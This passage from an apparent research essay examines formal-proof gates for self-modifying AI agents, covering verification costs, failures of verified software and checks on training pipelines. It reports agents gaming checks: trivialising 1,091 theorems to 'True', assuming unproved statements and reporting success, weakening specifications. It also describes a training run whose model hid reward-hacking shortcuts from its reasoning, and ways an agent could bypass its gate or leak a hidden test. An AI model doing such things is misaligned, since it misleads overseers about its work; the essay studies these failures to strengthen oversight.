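Every possible program is therefore within reach, including those without the rule or any veto protecting it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that protection must come from outside the program, through other software, hardware or an institution. They recommend regular outside audits and a human veto over self-modification.

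The proof is weaker than its conclusion suggests, because it shows only that a program could be rewritten without its safety rule, not that any particular program will be. It assumes a rewriting procedure chosen for this purpose and an evaluator that accepts everything. A program that correctly rejected every change to its safety rule would never follow this path, and the same kind of induction that protects a self-compiling compiler would protect the rule.

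A gate inside the agent covers only the changes that go through it. Most coding agents can run shell commands, and one command could overwrite the file that contains the gate. Even a perfect proof about how the gate treats proposals would not cover that change, because the agent never submitted it as a proposal.

The boundary has to enclose more than the proof checker. An agent could get around a proof gate by writing to any of the following:

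| Part of the system | What the agent could do |
|---|---|
| Proof checker | Install one that accepts everything |
| Specification | Weaken the property until the change satisfies it |
| Axioms and library contracts | Assume what it was supposed to prove |
| Build tools | Turn verified source code into a different program |
| Deployment path | Start a version that never went through the gate |
| Data that the rule protects | Change it directly, without using the verified code |
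| Archive of old versions | Delete the version people would want to restore |

Besides the checker and the specification, a proof gate depends on compilation, the step from source code to running program, which people are likely to forget. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* describes two ways to protect this step. One is a verified compiler such as CompCert. The other is a certifying compiler, which translates the proof along with the program so that the gate can check the new proof against the new program. Nobody has to trust a certifying compiler, so an agent could even be allowed to modify it.

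Deployment is simpler to protect but just as important, since a proof gate elsewhere in the system would not have stopped the agent in Irregular's experiment from installing its retrained model. Necula and Lee's kernel avoids this problem because it checks the same code it is about to run. In a larger system, the gate and the running agent may be on different machines. Approved fingerprints can then protect programs as well as weights, if the gate keeps a list of the programs it has accepted and the machine that starts the agent refuses to run anything else. The agent must not be able to change the list or the program that checks fingerprints against it.

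## What does proof cost, and how often does verified software still fail?

Formal verification used to take so much work that people attempted it for only a few important programs. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C that Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified in 2009. Proving that the code matches its specification took 200,000 lines of proof and about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken little more than two person-years.

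The verified C compiler CompCert took less work. Its first version had 42,000 lines and took about three person-years, spread over five years, according to *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). About three quarters of those lines were proof.

Klein and colleagues also recorded how much work it took to re-verify seL4 after later changes. Local optimisations took little effort. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. But one change to how programs reply to each other altered less than 5% of the code, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. The change broke invariants that much of the kernel relied on, so the team had to prove new ones throughout. Requiring proofs that take this long would have been impractical for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which went through 80 rounds of changes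 in two weeks.

### What agents can prove

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel. At 6,657 lines of code, xv6 is close to seL4 in size. The project took 102 days, including building the proof framework. The theorem is about the compiled program running on a detailed model of the processor, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. It covers interrupts, power failures and several cores running at once. It implies, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors.

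The proof is 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 lines for each line of the kernel, compared with 23 for seL4. Part of the difference comes from reasoning about individual machine instructions. The agents also wrote long, specific arguments where a person would have used a general-purpose proof command, because the long versions check faster, and nobody has to read them. But the researchers designed the main abstractions themselves, and their prompts were about three times as long as their paper.

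Wang and colleagues translated CompCert from Rocq into Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing many agents at once. The agents proved all 4,908 required results. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages to them suggested a technical approach. The agents used at least 83.5 billion tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), mostly to reread the same material. But translating a verified program is easier than verifying one from scratch, because the agents can follow the original theorems and proofs.

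Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports another translation, of the 1,276 formal statements in a textbook. Each translated statement needed a proof that it was equivalent to the original. Agents completed 97% without help. Six very hard statements blocked the rest. People spent about 15 hours solving those six, and the agents then finished the job. Theorem Labs estimates the whole task would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand. Textbook statements are much smaller than real software, but over 90% of these depended on earlier ones. The agents never succeeded when they tried to handle more than nine dependencies at once. They did much better when they could take verified results as given and prove only the next one.

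Agents have also become much better at writing small verified programs from English descriptions. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 161 such problems. For each one, the AI has to write a formal specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification, write the program and prove it correct. In 2025 the best systems completed one problem. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 completed 59 in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026).

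Many of the remaining failures came from errors in the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all these findings. Four problems had other defects that made them impossible to solve. Claude Code completed 151 of the other 157 if any defensible specification counts. The agents themselves judged which specifications were defensible, though the researchers inspected those judgements.

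These results came from general coding agents. In *RocqSmith* (Kozyrev, Khramov and colleagues, 2026), automatic tuning raised a simple proof agent's success rate from 19% to at most 43%, while a carefully hand-built agent using the same older model reached 53%. But *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that Claude Code, with a newer model and no special design for proofs, did better than purpose-built systems.

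### Keeping proofs up to date

Whether a proof gate is practical depends less on the work of writing the first proof than on the work of repairing it after each change. Agents have helped a great deal with these repairs. Any edit to xv6 can change the whole compiled program, because the compiler may choose different instructions and move everything to new addresses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would put up with fixing the proofs after every recompilation, but an agent did it within several hours each time.

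Wang and colleagues also tested whether an agent could keep changing a verified program. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make CompCert produce faster code while preserving its correctness theorem. In the Lean version, the agent designed three new optimisations and proved them correct without human input. Programs compiled with the modified version ran in 11.7% less time than those compiled with the original CompCert. In the Rocq version, the reduction was 2.3%. There was only one run of each, so this doesn't show that Lean caused the difference.

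During the Lean run, 106 versions of the compiler passed a full build with all their proofs, or about one every 14 minutes. That is fast enough for many kinds of self-modification. But CompCert has an unusually good specification. The compiled program must behave as its source code does, so the agent could change how the compiler worked without changing what it had to prove.

### What agents still do badly

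Agents are poor at choosing abstractions. When the xv6 agents worked on the file system, they described every operation in terms of individual bytes on the disk, and the proofs became unmanageable. The researchers had to make them define files and directories first. Agents also had trouble deciding which part of a concurrent program should control which data, though they could do the proofs once someone had decided.

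Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas and special cases without getting closer to a proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich usually had to discard the work and start again with a more precise goal. Asking the same agent to step back didn't help, but asking a second agent to review the design did. In one case, two reviewing agents and the original agent passed a plan back and forth about ten times in a few hours. The original agent then finished a task it had been stuck on for two days.

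Arnaud Spiwack, an experienced Rocq user, had an agent write and verify a small program for solving logic puzzles. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) reports that the proofs cost roughly 100 times as much to generate as the program. The work was much faster than writing both by hand, but slower than writing the program alone. The agent also tried to get around the proofs by changing the specification, assuming lemmas it should have proved, and once copying the entire program to avoid proving a revision correct.

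Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes using Claude Code in 2025 to formalise a research paper. This probably took longer than doing it by hand, mainly because Claude Code made a few conceptual mistakes that caused no error messages. It wrote its misunderstanding into comments and later relied on them. By 2026, however, AI had saved time on at least one similar project. Lean's developers report that Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify a safety checker for the programming language Move in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

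Even with better models, the proof assistant itself can be too slow. Verifying a program usually starts with a tool that turns the code and its specification into a list of statements to prove. Lean's developers acknowledge that this step "has not scaled so far" in proof assistants, including their own. They give the example of a program that reads a number *b*, copies it to *a*, and then repeatedly doubles *a* and subtracts *b*. Since 2*b* − *b* = *b*, *a* equals *b* after every repetition. The time Lean's standard tools needed to prove this grew faster than the length of the program.

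The developers built a new framework, SymM, whose running time grows only in proportion to the length, at least up to 1,000 repetitions. A later tool based on SymM can be over 100 times faster than its predecessor on some artificial benchmarks, according to Lean's release notes. The developers expected that verifying something as large as the Signal messaging software would be too slow without SymM.

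### How verified programs fail

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues ran randomly generated programs through C compilers, including the verified compiler CompCert, and reported more than 325 bugs. Kozyrev and colleagues describe CompCert as the only widely used C compiler in which the study found no miscompilation. That is true of CompCert's verified part, but Yang and colleagues did find errors in the unverified code that reads the source program. CompCert's developers then fixed those errors.

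In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers at once. They found 16 bugs, and none was in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified part to the network, the disk and other software, and these broke assumptions that the proofs relied on. Three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools.

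Newer systems fail for the same kinds of reasons: a wrong or missing specification, a wrong assumption about the environment, or a fault in the trusted base.

| What went wrong | Kind of fault | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| An encryption routine was correct only for the smallest key size | Wrong specification | Official test data for larger sizes |
| A malicious file could put lean-zip, the Lean version of the zlib compression library, out of action | Missing specification | Security testing |
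| A database gave inconsistent answers when the network delivered a message twice | Wrong assumption about the environment | The 2017 study |
| CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for its format | Wrong assumption about the environment | The assembler, which rejected it |
| The standard model of a RISC-V processor let one core restore a memory mapping that another had cleared | Wrong assumption about the environment | A failed attempt to prove xv6 correct |
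| A verification tool reported success when its solver crashed | Trusted base | The 2017 study |
| The software that runs compiled Lean programs wrote outside its allotted memory | Trusted base | Security testing of lean-zip |

The encryption routine comes from *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), which describes a large collection of security software that AI agents wrote and verified. The prover confirmed 49,280 statements about the software. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less labour than comparable work by hand, though this rests on a single comparison. Most of the proofs show only that the software avoids errors such as reading outside its memory, not that it computes the right result.

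One of Philipp's bugs shows what such a proof can miss. SSH, a standard for secure remote login, derives each encryption key by joining four pieces of data in a fixed order and scrambling the result. The agent swapped the second and third pieces. Every proof still succeeded because no specification covered the order. The program could connect to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, but the first encrypted message failed. If the agent had written both ends of the connection, both would have used the same wrong order and the connection would have worked.

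Wrong assumptions about the environment are hard to find by checking a proof. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* points out that a safety proof is about a model of how a program runs. The xv6 theorem, for instance, assumes that each core's writes to memory become visible to the other cores in the order the core made them. The RISC-V standard also allows processors that reorder writes, which the theorem doesn't cover. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), researchers deliberately put errors into a model of a game's rules. Neither a Lean-based check nor a simpler checker detected them, because the proofs were correct for the altered rules.

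Faults in proof checkers get more attention. Besides the bugs in Lean's kernel, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a bug in the function Lean uses to extract part of a string. The bug made Lean accept a nonsensical proof of the theorem, although the kernel was not at fault. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns about an optional command, native_decide, that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. This adds the whole compiler to the trusted base, and bugs there have led to proofs of false statements. A proof gate should therefore forbid the command.

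These faults are serious because one of them could let any change through, but they are easier to fix than wrong specifications. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers released a fix within an hour after someone reduced the false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture to a short example. Everyone who uses the checker benefits from such a fix, whereas each program has its own specification, which can have its own mistakes.

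### Why specifications are now the harder part

Agents can now write many of the proofs, so more of the remaining risk is that the theorems state the wrong properties, which a proof checker can't detect.

Even experts can easily get specifications wrong. About half of the reference specifications in the CLEVER benchmark were faulty, although people had written them carefully. Fifteen used "and" where "if ... then" was needed. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, provided the list isn't empty. If the specification says "the list is not empty *and* the result is its largest number", no program can satisfy it, because it is false whenever the list is empty.

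Trying to prove programs correct revealed only about half of these specification errors. For 34 of the faulty specifications, Claude Code wrote a program that did the wrong thing and proved that it met the specification. Comparing the specifications with their English descriptions exposed many more errors.

The problem gets worse when an agent writes both the program and its specification, because it can make the proof succeed without showing anything useful. The simplest way is to replace the theorem with one that is trivially true. When Wang and colleagues first checked their agents' translation of CompCert, they found that the code had compiled even though 1,091 theorems had been reduced to "True". If the reviewers had missed this, the agents could have "proved" those theorems instantly.

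A specification can also assume something impossible. "If spending is both below 0 and above 50, it will never exceed 100" is a valid theorem about every program, including one that spends without limit. *Algebraic World Model* tested six theorems that were empty, either because their assumptions were impossible or because they covered no starting states. Such theorems can pass Lean's checker, but a separate audit flagged all six.

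Comparing the agent's specification with a trusted one doesn't necessarily help. CLEVER treats two specifications *P* and *Q* as equivalent if

∀*f* ((∀*x* *P*(*f*, *x*)) ↔ (∀*x* *Q*(*f*, *x*)))

This formula is true when every program *f* that meets *P* for every input *x* also meets *Q* for every input, and vice versa. If no program can meet *P* and none can meet *Q*, both sides are always false, so the formula is true even if the two specifications are otherwise unrelated. Claude Code proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input or requiring, for each one, a program that meets it.

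An empty theorem can be much harder to spot in a large system. At one stage, the theorem that xv6 would recover from a crash assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it didn't cover recovering a disk that had been in use. An agent had noted this in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read that far and learned of it only when they asked whether the project was finished.

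An agent can weaken the check without changing the theorem. In Philipp's project, the agent couldn't prove some required statements, so it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent marked parts of the code as exempt from proof. An automatic ban on exemptions wasn't practical because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, needed them. People would have to decide which exemptions a proof gate should allow.

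### Who should write the specification?

People don't have to write every specification. A large proof needs thousands of intermediate ones, each describing what one part of the program guarantees to the rest. The xv6 agents wrote many of these, and the researchers didn't check them all closely. The final theorem won't follow from an intermediate specification that is too weak, and the agent can't prove that the code meets one that is too strong. People therefore mainly need to check the final theorem and the model it relies on, though the crash-recovery mistake shows that they must do so carefully.

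For some tasks, a program can generate the specification. Theorem Labs did this for *lf-lean* by requiring each translation to match its original. Under an ordinary mathematical notion of equivalence, all true statements are interchangeable, so "True" would have counted as a translation of "my compiler is correct". Theorem Labs therefore also had to require that the parts of each statement correspond. The same approach suits an agent that only rewrites its code for speed, as in CryptOpt.

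AI reviewers can help too, especially if they can compare the specification with something. The agents that found the 1,091 empty theorems were checking a translation against its source. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project to formalise statistical learning theory in which an AI reviewed three theorems several times while trying to prove them, without detecting that they were false. It kept restructuring the proofs until a person found counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every theorem before anyone tries to prove it.

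Wang and colleagues' agents did the same kind of review before most of the proof work began. Review and repair used about 59% of all tokens, far more than the proofs did. In hindsight, the researchers think they could have stopped reviewing earlier, but they could not have known that at the time.

### When proofs save work

Proofs can also make programming faster. In lean-zip, a theorem states that decompression restores the original data. If an agent rewrites the decompressor to run faster, the checker can confirm that the theorem still holds, so a reviewer doesn't have to study the new code and hope that the tests cover the unusual cases. The reviewer can concentrate on what the theorem leaves out, such as speed and the size of the compressed files. The agent can also try bolder changes, because a mistake that corrupts data will show up as a failed proof.

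Microsoft engineers are doing something similar with SymCrypt, the company's main cryptographic library. They are rewriting it in Rust and using Lean to verify it, while other engineers keep optimising the code for different processors. "We are verifying code faster than we can write it," says Son Ho, who works on the project and is quoted by Lean's developers.

Spiwack's experience was the opposite, probably because the specification kept changing. The central invariant was about 50 lines long, and Spiwack got it wrong several times. Each time, the agent spent a long time trying to prove something false. In lean-zip and SymCrypt, people know what the code should compute before they optimise it, but someone designing a new planning method for an agent may not know exactly what it should do until it has been tried.

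## What can be proved about a training pipeline or a trained model?

People know exactly what much of the code that trains a model should compute, so a gate can require proof that an agent's faster version computes the same thing as the original. But a correct program can still train on the wrong data or reward the wrong thing, and nobody can work out from the code and the data how the finished model will behave. Proofs about the code are already practical for some of the largest models. Proofs about how a run uses its data and rewards are possible but less developed, and there is often no precise statement to prove about how a large model behaves.

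### Splitting a model across thousands of chips

Researchers usually define a model as if it ran on a single device. Other software then divides the work among thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), and this step is easy to get wrong. In *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) counted 79 bugs of this kind in the records of three training systems. Many produce no error message, so a run can continue for weeks with wrong results. Testing often misses them because dividing the work also changes how numbers round, so a small discrepancy may be harmless.

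Suppose one step of the model multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. For (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8), the result is 5 + 12 + 21 + 32 = 70. If two GPUs split the work, the first computes 5 + 12 = 17, the second computes 21 + 32 = 53, and a communication step adds the two. If a programmer leaves out the communication step, the program doesn't crash, but one GPU continues with 17 and the other with 53.

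TrainVerify, the system that Lu and colleagues built, catches this by replacing the numbers with symbols. Z3, an automatic solver, then checks that

*a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + *a*<sub>3</sub>*b*<sub>3</sub> + *a*<sub>4</sub>*b*<sub>4</sub> = (*a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub>) + (*a*<sub>3</sub>*b*<sub>3</sub> + *a*<sub>4</sub>*b*<sub>4</sub>)

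for all possible values. Without the communication step, the solver returns values for which the two versions differ. If *f* is the original model and *g* the distributed one, the property is that *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x*. It covers a whole round of training, including the gradients, which show how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors.

No solver could handle a model with hundreds of billions of weights in one piece, so TrainVerify cuts both versions into matching stages. If every stage turns equal inputs into equal outputs, so does the whole. TrainVerify also shrinks the arrays of numbers. Matrix multiplication applies the same formula to every entry, and Lu and colleagues proved that two versions that agree on suitably small arrays also agree on large ones. The small arrays must still leave at least two terms in each sum, because a missing addition would go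 unnoticed in a sum with only one term.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | GPUs in the plan | Checking time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 | 512 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 | 70 | 512 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 | 405 | 8,192 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 | 128 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 236 | 512 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 2,048 | 9.0 |

All of this ran on one 32-core machine with a lot of memory. Requiring a nine-hour check is reasonable before a training run that will last weeks, though slow for scaffold edits. Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 known bugs on a smaller setup, and TrainVerify detected each within a minute. It also found new bugs in the training framework it was built on. Some plans split a long text across several GPUs but encoded each piece as if it were the start of the text.

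If an agent only changes how the work is divided among devices, the single-device model already serves as the specification. But if it invents a new operation, somebody has to define that operation for the checker. Lu and colleagues spent 32 hours defining 40 operations by hand.

A gate would need to handle exceptions more carefully than a tool for finding bugs does. Some distributed plans are deliberately inexact. DeepSeek-V3's engineers, for example, reduced communication during training by letting each piece of text use only the parts of the model on certain machines. TrainVerify lets its user replace such a step with the exact calculation before comparing the two versions. That is reasonable when the user is an engineer looking for bugs, but an agent with the same option could choose which differences go unchecked.

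### The code underneath

TrainVerify checks the plan but assumes that the software that carries it out is correct. That software includes the GPU kernels, which are the small programs that do the arithmetic. Lu and colleagues considered verifying everything impractical because hardware vendors keep some of the code closed and new methods appear constantly.

*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017) describes an earlier attempt to prove a whole training system correct by building a small one, Certigrad, from scratch. Certigrad trains models that involve random choices, and its developers used Lean to prove that the gradients it calculates are correct on average. Training the same model took only 7% longer per pass through the data in Certigrad than in TensorFlow, Google's standard software, when both ran on two processor cores. The proofs added a lot of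 work, but the developers found programming less mentally demanding because they didn't have to remember how all the parts fitted together. The proofs treat numbers as exact, and Certigrad relies on an unverified library for basic matrix operations.

Agents can now do much of this for the kernels themselves. In *LARK* (2026), agents split a GPU kernel into segments and write Lean proofs that each segment matches a reference version in PyTorch, a library for defining and training models. People only have to check the Lean definitions of the basic operations, which they can do before any agent writes a kernel. LARK verified nine of ten kernels picked at random from popular software for running language models. In the tenth it found a data race, a bug in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once and the result depends on which one goes first. *Verify Implementation Equivalence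 of Large Models* (2026) addresses the related problem of comparing versions of one model written for different frameworks.

Both LARK and TrainVerify assume exact arithmetic, but real training rounds numbers. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, 256 + 1 rounds to 256. So (256 + 1) − 256 gives 0, while (256 − 256) + 1 gives 1, although the two are equal in exact arithmetic. A verified rewrite that changes the order of additions can therefore still make training less stable. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) tries to include rounding in its proofs. It also criticises an earlier system, ProofWright, for having a language model translate each kernel into the prover's language. If the model mistranslates a kernel, the proof applies to a different program from the one that runs.

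### How Google checked AlphaEvolve's changes

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025), has changed both the software and the hardware that Google uses to train its models. It found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into blocks in a kernel used to train Gemini. According to Google Cloud, this made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, this was a small step towards an agent improving its own successor.

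AlphaEvolve normally relies on testing. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies starting code and an evaluator. Language models propose changes, the system compiles and scores each candidate, and only correct programs with high scores stay in the pool. A program counts as correct if it passes the evaluator's checks. Dividing a matrix multiplication differently doesn't change the exact answer, so a kernel change like this one would suit the kind of proof that LARK produces.

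AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips (TPUs). Google DeepMind (2025) required the new circuit to pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that it still worked correctly, and VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that the chip's designers validated it. A stricter standard makes sense for a chip, which nobody can patch after it leaves the factory. Verification is also easier in one respect, because a circuit that only does arithmetic has a fixed number of input wires. Rice's theorem is therefore no obstacle, and an algorithm can always determine whether two such circuits agree. With 64 wires there are about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible inputs, too many to test one by one, but chip designers have long had tools that can prove agreement without trying them all.

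### Proving which data went into a model

None of these proofs would reveal a mistake in the training objective. If the original program rewards the wrong thing, a faithful 8,192-GPU version of it will still pass TrainVerify. A gate on a training pipeline therefore also needs to check what goes into a run.

The easiest property to state is that an agent trained its successor only on approved data. Inspecting the finished model is a poor way to check this, because there are fundamental limits on inferring from a model whether a particular record was in its training data (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, 2025). Instead, the trainer can collect evidence during training. The trainer first publishes a digital fingerprint of the approved dataset, then produces a cryptographic proof that the new weights came from applying a stated procedure to data with that fingerprint. A zero-knowledge proof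 lets outsiders check this without seeing the data.

A Lean proof about training code covers every run of that code, while a cryptographic proof covers one run and has to be produced again for the next. However, the cryptographic proof is evidence of what actually happened during the run, which a theorem about source code can't provide. It can't show that the data were good, because a poisoned dataset can be fingerprinted just as a clean one can. The computation required is also still a problem for large models, since the trainer has to translate every weight update into a form the cryptography can handle.

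### A penalty that read the model's reasoning

Some mistakes affect what the reward code has access to, not the data. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases. The run was small and didn't contribute to any public model.

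According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving better. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less often.

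A proof gate could in principle have caught this error before training began. Google doesn't propose one, and what follows is only an illustration of how such a property might look. Let *r* be the model's reasoning, *a* its final answer and *P*(*a*, *r*) the penalty. The property is:

*for every answer a and all reasoning texts r and r′, P(a, r) = P(a, r′)*

In words, changing the reasoning while keeping the answer the same never changes the penalty. Computer scientists call this kind of property noninterference. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982 to state that secret information doesn't affect what the public can see. This information-flow property becomes an invariant of the pipeline if every edit must preserve it to pass the gate.

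Suppose the penalty code subtracts a point whenever it finds the phrase "hard-code the expected output", and a programmer mistakenly passes it the whole transcript. Two transcripts with the same answer can then get different penalties. If the reasoning in one contains the phrase, the penalty is 1, and if the reasoning in the other says "solve this properly" instead, the penalty is 0. This pair is a counterexample to the property, so it can't be proved.

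A subtler version of the bug could survive ordinary tests. Suppose the code looks for a marker that ends the reasoning and passes on only what comes after it, but passes on everything if there is no marker. Tests with complete transcripts succeed. But if the model runs out of space while it is still reasoning, it never writes the marker. The answer is then empty, and the penalty depends entirely on the reasoning. Someone trying to prove the property would have to consider this case. (Google's error may have had quite a different cause.)

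The proof can be short even if the penalty comes from another neural network with billions of weights, because it only has to show that the network never receives *r*, directly or through something computed from it, such as the length of the whole transcript. What the network does with the answer doesn't matter. Ordinary access controls could give most of the same protection by running the penalty code in a process that can't access the reasoning, though somebody would still have to separate the reasoning from the answer correctly.

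The property to prove is that the reasoning doesn't influence the penalty when the answer is held fixed. Without that condition, the property would be false in any useful system, because the reasoning influences the answer and the answer determines the penalty. For the same reason, the proof can't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative. When an answer is penalized, training usually makes the reasoning that led to it less likely too. Google's comparison run suggests that this indirect effect was small there, but one run can't show that it always is.

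### Keeping a test hidden

The same kind of statement can express that a test stayed hidden. Let *W*(*D*, *H*) be the weights produced by training on data *D* while *H* is the hidden test. If *W*(*D*, *H*) = *W*(*D*, *H′*) for every pair of tests *H* and *H′*, then the test has not influenced the model.

Few self-improving agents could meet this requirement, because they use test scores to decide which version to keep. Suppose the test has 100 yes-or-no questions, so the answer key is 100 bits. Each score is one of 101 values and carries at most a little under 7 bits, so 80 rounds can carry up to about 530 bits, far more than the key contains. An agent could work out the key by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. If the gate returned only "accept" or "reject", 80 rounds could reveal at most 80 bits.

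It is therefore more realistic to limit how much the test reveals than to forbid any influence. The gate could prove that the agent learns only one accept-or-reject decision about the test per round, and people could replace the test before those decisions reveal too much. A separate test kept unused until the end can still meet the strict requirement of no influence.

Proving that nobody tampered with the evaluator is simpler, since the gate can compare the evaluator's fingerprint before and after the run. But the property also has to cover all of the evaluator's inputs, or an agent could repeat what happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers.

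### Bounding what a network can do

The most desirable proof after a training run would be about the weights. Neural-network verifiers are programs that produce such proofs by calculating limits on a network's output for a whole set of inputs at once.

Suppose a network has two units and one input *x*, which can be anything from −1 to 1. Both units are of a common type that outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The first unit receives *x*, the second receives −*x*, and the network adds their outputs. We want to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method tracks the range of possible values through the network. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method ignores that the two outputs are never both positive.

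The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If *x* is 0 or more, the second unit outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If *x* is 0 or less, the first unit outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1. This proves the property for every *x* in the range, including the infinitely many that nobody tested.

The computation needed for splitting grows very quickly. Each unit can be on or off, so 300 units have up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a verifier that avoids most of these splits, and used it on networks of this size from an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system. One property required the network's score for "no need to turn" to stay on the correct side of a fixed threshold whenever the other aircraft was far away and much slower. These networks are close to ideal for a verifier because each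 has only five inputs, all of them physical quantities such as distance or speed.

Newer verifiers keep track of how each value depends on the inputs, which gives tighter limits, and they can handle much larger networks if the set of inputs is small. In the field's annual competition, which held its sixth round in 2025, most of the properties to be checked are either that a small change to an image doesn't change its label or that a controller's output stays within limits. Since 2022 the competition has included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of the properties for it allow only a single pixel to change. The largest model in TrainVerify's tests has almost 5,000 times as many parameters as that classifier.

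TrainVerify can handle so many weights because it treats them as symbols and proves that two calculations give the same result whatever the weights are. A verifier for a trained model, however, has to determine what that model's particular weights do. Comparing two trained networks with different weights is hard for the same reason. Lu and colleagues mention a solver-based method for showing that one network approximately matches another, but it was limited to networks with at most two layers and some thousands of neurons.

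Language models are also harder to verify than image classifiers of the same size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>500</sup> possible prompts of 100 tokens. Two prompts that differ by one word, such as "not", may call for opposite answers, so it is of little use to require that small changes to a prompt leave the answer the same. The model also writes its reply one token at a time, adding each token to the input for the next. Nobody appears to have proved a property like "refuses to help with a cyberattack" for a large language model over all prompts, and Irregular's retrained model shows how easily such a property can disappear.

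### Why nobody can state "remains honest"

There is no accepted formal statement of honesty, so more computing power alone would not let anyone prove that a successor remains honest. Each obvious attempt to write one leaves out something important.

A requirement that the model never write anything false would not capture honesty. A person who repeats a mistake from a textbook is wrong but honest, and somebody can deceive a customer with carefully chosen true statements. To check the requirement, a verifier would also need a formal description of the world and a way to translate any English sentence into it.

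Requiring that the model never write anything it believes to be false is closer to what people mean, but the specification then has to define which patterns inside the network count as beliefs. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that reads a network's internal values and estimates whether the network treats a statement as true. They could then state a precise property, such as that the model never answers "yes" when the probe reads "false". A proof of that property would only relate the model's answers to the probe's readings. Further training can change how the network represents information, so the probe may stop tracking what the model believes, and the theorem could remain true of a model that had started to lie. An agent that controls its successor's training could even cause this deliberately.

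A third option is to require the successor to give the same answers as its predecessor to a list of questions, which avoids having to define honesty. This requirement is precise, and anyone can check it for a finite list by running both models. But it covers only the listed questions, and it preserves the old model's errors along with its honesty, much like Amin's rule that every existing result must stay the same.

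For narrower properties, a contract enforced around the model can give a guarantee that survives retraining, which a proof about the model's weights can't. SEVerA's wrappers, for example, do this by checking each output and replacing any that fail. But a wrapper needs a program that can recognise a bad output, and writing one for dishonesty requires the same missing definition.

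## How much protection do gates without proofs give?

When nobody can state or prove the property that matters, a gate has to rely on weaker evidence. It can run tests, have another model review the change, score the change on hidden data or apply a statistical test, and people can undo a change that turns out badly. Most of these methods can measure whether a change helps, which a proof usually can't, but each can also let a bad change through.

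### The database that stored nothing

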